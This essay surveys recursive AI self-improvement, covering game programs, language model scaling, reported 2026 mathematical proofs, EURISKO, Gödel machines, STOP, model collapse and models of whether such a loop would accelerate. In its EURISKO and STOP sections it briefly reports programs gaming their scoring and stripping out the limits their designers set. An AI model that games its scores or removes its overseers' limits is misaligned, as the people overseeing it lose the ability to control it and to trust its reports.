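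An intelligence explosion also requires skill at designing machines, which a network doesn't gain by learning to play superhuman Go. However long it trains, it can't produce a better search procedure or a better formula for $\ell$.

Self-play also shows how people can build a system that is more skilled than they are. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, and anyone who knows the rules can tell who won. If it had only copied human players, it would have struggled to become much better than them. Its designers needed a reliable test of success and a procedure for learning from the results, both of which are much easier to obtain than skill at Go. Many kinds of work, however, have no test as reliable as the rules of a game.

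### What improved language models up to 2024

Language models have a broader advantage over their designers than game programs do. The engineers design the network, collect the text and choose what the training rewards. The model learns grammar, facts, translation and programming from the text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, covered a wider range of languages, law and medicine than any of the company's engineers could, but the engineers were still much better at any project that took days.

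These models are a problem for Larson's argument. In *Ghosts in the machine*, Broad (2021) recounts Larson's use of "the box is in the pen", a sentence that a researcher identified in the 1960s as difficult for machine translation. Google Translate still chose the French word for a writing pen, although a box cannot fit inside one. Larson concluded that no past or current computing method could lead from narrow to general intelligence. Later language models translate the sentence correctly, and they too learn by finding patterns in data. They may do this without abduction, but then common sense about boxes and pens requires less abduction than Larson thought.

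Most of the progress up to 2024 came from people supplying more computation and data and finding better algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. The amount of training text also grew, from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3 to about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024.

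People also found better ways to use the same chips. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. The computation needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, which comes to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Its Chinchilla model had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$. For nearly the same computation, Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

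*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that algorithmic improvements halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It found that growth in computation contributed even more to the overall improvement in performance.

In four years, language models went from writing paragraphs that tended to wander off the subject to passing many professional exams. During that time, developers used models to score other models' answers and to write some of the training data, and from 2021 programmers had tools that completed their code. But these were small additions to a process that people funded and directed. Large, fast gains in capability are therefore not in themselves evidence of a self-improvement loop, and preventing such a loop would not be enough to stop AI from becoming more capable.

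### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026 AI began to solve mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces these results from the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the 706 results that OpenAI released at once in October. The most famous result came in November.

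The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If this is true, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and proved that exact statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

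*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he had the plan to combine two different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested, among other things, linking constructions called theta lifts into a chain whose length is the square root of the length of the sum under study.

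In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) emphasises the months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. That conclusion is harder to apply to mathematics in general, because people contributed much less to the results of the following two weeks.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns the permanent of an $n \times n$ grid of numbers:

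$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} a_{1\sigma(1)}\, a_{2\sigma(2)} \cdots a_{n\sigma(n)}$$

The permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix adds up the products from every way of choosing one number from each row and each column. The determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, has the same terms but with minus signs on half of them, and it can be calculated quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that any method of calculating it built from additions and multiplications needs at least $\exp(\log^{4/3} n)$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For any fixed $k$, this is larger than the polynomial $n^k = \exp(k \log n)$ once $n$ is large enough.

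The science journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points, which computer scientists had sought for decades. Its three human authors credit AI with the main ideas and say they checked and simplified those ideas.

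On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers leaves some line through the origin in place, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. For decades, mathematicians had wondered whether something similar is true in infinite-dimensional spaces. Claude built a transformation of such a space that leaves no smaller closed subspace in place except the origin. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the proof passed three separate checking programs.

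These results come from number theory, the theory of computation and the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, so the models outperform their builders at much more than a single game. They also outperformed mathematicians, none of whom had solved these problems. But people may not have been far behind on all of them. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long and, by his own account, still has problems.

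Experts misjudged what the machines would be able to do. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that AI might help prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050.

### From single domains to general ability

AI has written much of the code at the leading laboratories since 2025, so earlier models contributed to the 2026 models that produced these proofs. That makes the 2026 models imperfect examples of people building something better than themselves. A defender of the premise could say that people and machines together built something that people alone could not. That defence doesn't apply to Samuel's program, Deep Blue, AlphaZero or the language models of the early 2020s. People have therefore been building machines that outperform them in single domains since 1959.

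No machine has yet outperformed people at everything, and the mathematics results are only limited evidence about whether one will. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose success that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He points out that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Biology and business have no equivalent. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

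The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly fair. Mathematics in Lean resembles a game because the rules are fixed and a program can check whether a proof succeeds. But a chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician has to think of constructions that no one has listed. Claude's chain of theta lifts was a guess of this sort, and it seems to count as something close to abduction. However, checking is unusually reliable in this field, and a bad guess about a patient or a company may take years to discover.

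Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He and Marcus agree that reliable checking was important to the success, but disagree about how far it will extend the methods beyond mathematics. AI research is only partly testable in this way. A program can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but not whether a line of research is worth pursuing for the next two years. A model could therefore become better than its builders at the measurable parts of their work while remaining worse at the rest, and worse than most people at some unrelated tasks. Kelly would have no reason to call such a model smarter than people, but it could still speed up the development of its successor.

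## Programs built to improve themselves, 1959 to 2024

Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 improved its own play, but it could choose features only from a list he had written. Over the next 65 years, some researchers tried to build programs that could also change how they improved.

### AM and EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with simple concepts about sets and roughly 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for defining new concepts and deciding which to pursue. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

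Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how AM reached the prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another, a heuristic turned the overlap into a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, and the numbers with only such factorisations were the primes. Another heuristic then restricted addition to primes. The sums seemed to be the even numbers, so AM proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

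AM's progress then slowed. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that this had worked because Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to one useful definition often produces another. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them rarely produced anything useful. AM also had no way to find new heuristics for the new subjects it reached.

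Haase, who rebuilt parts of the program, also found that the heuristic AM used to get from sets to numbers worked only once, because it could do nothing further with the concept it had produced. Lenat himself had named that concept "Numbers" and so supplied some of its meaning.

Lenat designed AM's successor, EURISKO, to treat heuristics as concepts, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that the results were terrible at first. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and almost any change made it useless. Over several years he split the blocks into many small labelled parts, cutting the average block from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce valid heuristics. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics,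 but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO sometimes improved the way it searched for heuristics. It once loosened a heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in its conditions. The new version was a mistake, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote a rule against that kind of change. Samuel's program could not do this, because its learning procedure never changed.

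EURISKO's best-known success came in a wargame based on Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones and turned the differences into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical first exchange it lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, and after a few more exchanges the enemy had none left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

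Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left enough crew to run the ship.

Lenat did much of the work himself. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

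Lenat also had to stop the program from cheating. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers after EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to modify. He had hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that selected its next task, but its changes to that code always caused bugs. He blamed this partly on its "inadequate mastery of programming".

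For decades other researchers had to rely largely on Lenat's account. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to explain its results. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat guarded EURISKO's code closely and later said he had kept no copy. The code was found in public archives in 2023, and EURISKO can now run again.

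### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, set a much stricter standard for self-improvement. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. He dismissed Lenat's program as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous".

A Gödel machine runs two routines side by side. One works on the machine's task, and the other looks for a useful rewrite together with a proof. The proofs start from axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, its environment and a utility function, $u$, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that

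$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that, given the axioms, waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. The machine can also rewrite the routine that searches for proofs.

Finding the proofs is the main practical difficulty. Schmidhuber's initial search tries short programs that write proofs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If such a program has $l$ instructions, each from a set of $K$, finding it can take about $K^l$ times as long as running it. With 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the factor is $10^{20}$. A computer running a billion steps a second would need more than 3,000 years, even if the right program finished in one step. The machine could in principle speed up its search, but it would have to find the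 first proof by the slow method.

Another problem is that nobody can write axioms about the world, or about how a neural network learns, from which a machine could prove that a new training method will produce a better programmer. Schmidhuber allows for axioms about probabilities, but someone still has to supply them.

Some useful rewrites also have no proof, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. But engineers rarely prove that a change will help; they try it and measure the result, so they can use many improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore.

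Ten years later, nobody at IDSIA had finished a working version. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, a researcher there, described a system that could inspect its own running code about 50 million times a second. He thought Löb's theorem might cause trouble. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so a program may be unable to prove that it should trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

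Schmidhuber's group had already built systems in the 1990s that did not require proof. These systems modified their own learning procedures and undid any changes that had not led to faster gains in reward. Zhang and colleagues note that later practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, also replace proof with testing.

### Neural architecture search

Engineers who build a neural network must decide how many layers it has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated some of these decisions. They used one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Each round had three steps:

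1. The controller proposed a design.
2. A computer built the network and trained it to recognise small photographs.
3. The network's accuracy served as a reward for the controller, which became more likely to propose similar designs if the accuracy was high.

The search used 800 graphics processors and tried 12,800 designs. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, about 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar kind.

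Neural architecture search used AI to design AI, but it was not recursive. A network that recognises photographs cannot design other networks, so better designs did not improve the controller that proposed them. People had also chosen the parts the controller could use. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a well-run random search could match some leading methods, which suggests that much of the success came from the choice of parts.

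In 2020, Google researchers introduced AutoML-Zero, a search with much more freedom. It started with basic mathematical operations and, by mutating and selecting programs, rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them, both known for decades. The added freedom made the search much harder, and people still had to provide the tasks and the scoring method.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

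Language models let researchers propose program changes that were much more likely to make sense than random ones. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used a language model to improve a program that improves programs.

This program, the improver $I$, takes a piece of code $s$ and a way of scoring it, $u$. It asks a language model, $L$, for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers scored the improver itself by its average success on a set of tasks, $D$:

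$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

They then gave the improver its own code to work on:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement when the language model was GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

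GPT-4 suggested established search methods, such as keeping several promising solutions and developing them in parallel. The researchers took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on tasks for which nobody had tuned it:

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
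| The string puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string problem from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

These results are good evidence that a program can make itself a better general-purpose improver. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 never changed. The improver could still use only ideas that GPT-4 could suggest.

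The experiment also produced cheating similar to EURISKO's. The researchers wrote limits on running time and the number of calls into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the score.

### Self-rewarding language models

In January 2024 researchers at Meta and New York University tried changing the model itself. When a language model trains on people's preferences between answers, the quality and quantity of those judgements limit what it can learn, so the researchers had the model judge its own answers. Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five. The researchers then trained it to give answers more like the highest-scoring one. The new model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

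An automatic judge preferred the first version's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, and the third version's 20.4% of the time. The model also became slightly better at judging answers. Its preferences matched people's 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Unlike in STOP, both the model and the signal that trained it improved.

However, the answers more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. The model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. It could also pass its errors of judgement on to the next version. Later in 2024, a follow-up study found that the gains levelled off quickly because the method did little to train the model's judgement. The study added a step in which the model assessed its own assessments, which improved the results but left the model as the only judge.

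### Model collapse

Repeated training on a model's own output can also make it worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. A simple example is a model that learns the average and spread of some numbers. It takes $n$ numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve from them and generates $n$ new numbers for the next model. A small sample tends to miss rare values, so the usual estimate of the variance, $\sigma^2$, is slightly too low on average:

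$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k+1}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_k^2$$

With 100 numbers in each generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is about 37% of the original. The later models have lost most of the unusual values, although the procedure was not designed to remove them.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported something similar in language models in 2024. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

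The damage depends on what happens to the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new output to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of generations, $n$. If the data accumulate, each generation's output is a smaller share of the total, and the error grows only as

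$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < 1.65$$

It therefore never reaches twice its initial size. Their experiments with language models also showed that accumulating data prevented collapse.

Zhang and colleagues cite a more pessimistic result, in which even a tiny proportion of generated data stopped larger training sets from improving a model. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid getting steadily worse without getting better, but a self-improvement loop requires it to get better.

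A model can improve by training on its own output if that output is checked. Zelikman had earlier worked on STaR, a method in which a model attempts problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The check adds information the model didn't already have, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. Model collapse is therefore a serious obstacle for a model that learns only from its own unchecked output, but much less of one on tasks where the output can be verified.

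### What people kept fixed

In each of the programs that ran, people fixed something that limited how far the improvement could go:

| System | What it could improve | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Weights and choice of features | The list of features and the learning procedure |
| AM | Mathematical concepts | The heuristics |
| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics | The protected code, with regular weeding by Lenat |
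| Neural architecture search | Network designs | The available parts, the test and the search method |
| STOP | The improver's code | The language model and the score |
| Self-rewarding models | Answers and judgements | The scoring instructions and the training method |

EURISKO is evidence that programs needed more than the freedom to change themselves, since it was free to change its control code and broke it every time. The Gödel machine may change any part of itself, but the standard of proof it has to meet makes it impractical. To benefit from more freedom, a program needs enough skill to find good changes and a reliable way to recognise them. STOP's results fit this explanation, because the same procedure helped with GPT-4 but made results worse with GPT-3.5.

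### Sixty years without a working loop

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes this history as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He says that sixty years after I. J. Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. In his account, every experiment produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people devised all the major advances in network design from 2023 to 2025. He answers the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by arguing that such a long absence should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

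He is right that an absence can be evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely people were to see a loop by 2025 if one was possible. Let $H$ be the claim that people can build a self-sustaining loop, and let $E$ be the fact that nobody had seen one by then. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

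If $H$ is false, nobody could have seen a loop, so $P(E \mid \text{not } H) = 1$. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in $H$. If a possible loop would have had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025, its absence should lower their confidence to about 9%. If it would have had only a 20% chance, their confidence should fall to about 44%.

For most of the sixty years, an experiment probably had very little chance of success. Even if EURISKO's computer had performed ten million operations a second, its 1,300 hours on the wargame would have come to about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Training DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022 took about ten billion times as many. EURISKO also lacked the general programming ability to change its own control code safely, and no program had much of that ability before the language models of the early 2020s. Experiments have therefore had a reasonable chance of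 success for closer to four years than to sixty.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in the 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, failures below it are weak evidence of what would happen above it. But anyone can explain away a failure by saying that the threshold is a little higher, so the idea is useful only if its defenders say in advance where they expect the threshold to be.

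El Louadi rejects the idea of a threshold because progress up to 2025 had been smooth, but his main graph cannot show this. He calculated its "observed" line from the growth in training computation, using a formula that converts computation into expected performance. The line would look smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development, because the calculation leaves out any such effect.

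He also points out that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But GPT-4 already scored about 86% in 2023, which left only about 14 points to gain. Higher spending also doesn't show that each improvement had become more expensive, since companies also spend more when they expect research to pay off.

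The long absence of a self-improvement loop counts against people who expected one early, such as Good, who thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. It also counts against the hope that a clever set of rules on a small computer would be enough to start one. It is much weaker evidence about systems that can write and test large programs.

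Showing a loop would require an experiment with several rounds in which nobody removed the bad changes by hand. In each round, the researchers would give the new improver and its predecessor the same amount of computation and have each produce a successor. If the new improver's successor were consistently better, and the gains did not shrink from round to round, that would be strong evidence of a loop. EURISKO could not have provided this evidence, because Lenat kept removing its bad heuristics by hand. STOP came closer, but its published comparisons measured how well the improvers solved ordinary tasks.

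El Louadi sets an even stricter standard, requiring improvement to be sustained, open-ended and autonomous. A company where AI sped up research but people still chose the projects would not meet it. His paper came out before the 2026 measurements of faster progress inside AI companies.

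## Whether self-improvement would speed up or run out

The experiments up to 2024 did not settle whether a self-improvement loop, if one started, would speed up or peter out. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this from general principles, and economists have more recently reduced the question to a few quantities that companies could measure.

### The case for compounding

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers split I. J. Good's argument into steps that opponents can dispute separately:

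1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. They will soon extend their methods and build AI that is more intelligent than any person.
3. That AI will design a significantly more intelligent successor, which will do the same in turn, and so on.
4. After enough generations there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

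He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each later one. The argument assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision stops anyone from building the next system.

The third step depends on the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing AI rises in proportion to intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations. But Chalmers points out that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

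His evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The argument needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of AI system and for a hundred generations or so. It also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, which answers part of Kevin Kelly's objection. Any skill that helps to increase itself would be enough, such as programming ability, as long as the abilities people care about rise with it.

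Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. In one, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument rules out such a series by definition, because each generation has to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. That keeps the logic valid but doesn't show that real systems would improve this way. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI could get so far beyond people, and thought the outcome might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of the commentators had concentrated on.

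He also passed on a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. It defines a superteacher as someone better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". But a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and there is a limit to how much human brains can learn. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone can't establish an explosion, and the case for one has to come from evidence about the returns to AI research.

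### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad replies in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

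Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and people into the work. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from whoever studies it.

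A process can also slow down because one part is hard to improve. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, they can make the whole algorithm at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. The smallest transistors are also already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad objects that the example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the returns would hold up over many generations. Thorstad also argues that using the example this way confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

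World population shows the risk of extrapolating a trend too far. In 1960, researchers published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026 if its accelerating growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad is less convincing about how to measure progress. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The choice of scale is also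 a problem for the other side, since Chalmers concedes that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on its logarithm.

The rising difficulty of research is a stronger objection, but it isn't conclusive either. Unlike new drugs, which don't do drug research, better AI can do more AI research. A company's progress might still speed up when each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, provided that each one more than doubles the research the company can do.

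### Environment and losses

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its tools and the culture around it as well as its brain, and that people who expect an intelligence explosion wrongly consider only the brain. In his view, a person with an exceptional brain who grew up alone in the wild would not discover physics, and improving that brain further would make little difference. Chollet also regarded science as a self-improving system, because it produces instruments and methods that help with further science. He thought it had progressed at a roughly steady rate even though the resources going into it grew exponentially.

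Chalmers had already answered other critics who emphasised the body and culture. He said that designers could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. AI companies do something similar when they let agents work with large collections of code, the results of earlier experiments and other agents. But AI can't quickly change everything in its environment. An AI that invents a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it. Chollet's objection therefore matters less if AI can improve a lot with the hardware and data that companies already have.

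The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for a loop in which models help build their successors but friction reduces the gain. For instance, agents might repeat one another's experiments or produce more code than people can review. METR lists Lambert among the writers who apply "recursive self-improvement" only to faster-than-exponential growth. Losses alone don't rule out such growth, because the remaining gain may still be large enough.

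### A model of the loop

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty mostly concern ordinary improvements, such as training on more text, which could run out long before that point.

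Economists have a more exact version of this balance, which Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, $L$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ represents how quickly ideas become harder to find.

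If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as $A$ rises, as it does in Thorstad's fishing pond. But suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth then accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or equivalently if

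$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ measures the returns to research effort. During steady growth, it is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the research effort put into it. (Ord uses $r$ for a different quantity, $1+\lambda-\beta$, but his condition for acceleration is the same.) Ajeya Cotra has also used a model in the other direction, to convert measured progress into researcher uplift.

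If $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, every doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.1}$, an increase of about 7%. If $\lambda = 0.35$ and $\beta$ is unchanged, every doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.15}$, a decrease of about 10%. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Change in growth rate per doubling | Doublings in ten years |
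|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 10 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −10% | 7 |

Near the threshold, acceleration and slowdown look similar for the first few years, but the gap between them later becomes enormous. In the first row, the software has doubled about 40 times by the end of year 14.

A loop with $r$ below 1 can also matter a great deal. Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold in the case in the last row of the table. The growth rate jumps to $10^{0.35}$, or about 2.2, times its earlier level, then declines, but it doesn't return to that level until the software is more than 200 times as efficient. So even if Thorstad is right that growth would not keep accelerating, people might still have to deal with a long period of unusually fast progress.

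Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes losses of the kind that Lambert describes. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of people whom each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}$$

The numerator contains $a$, the amount by which an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and $\chi$, the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and release. The denominator, $h$, is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In the simple model without losses, $a$ is $\lambda$ and $h$ is $\beta$, so $\mathcal{R}$ equals $r$. If a fifth of the gain is lost, $\mathcal{R}$ in the table's first case falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and growth slows.

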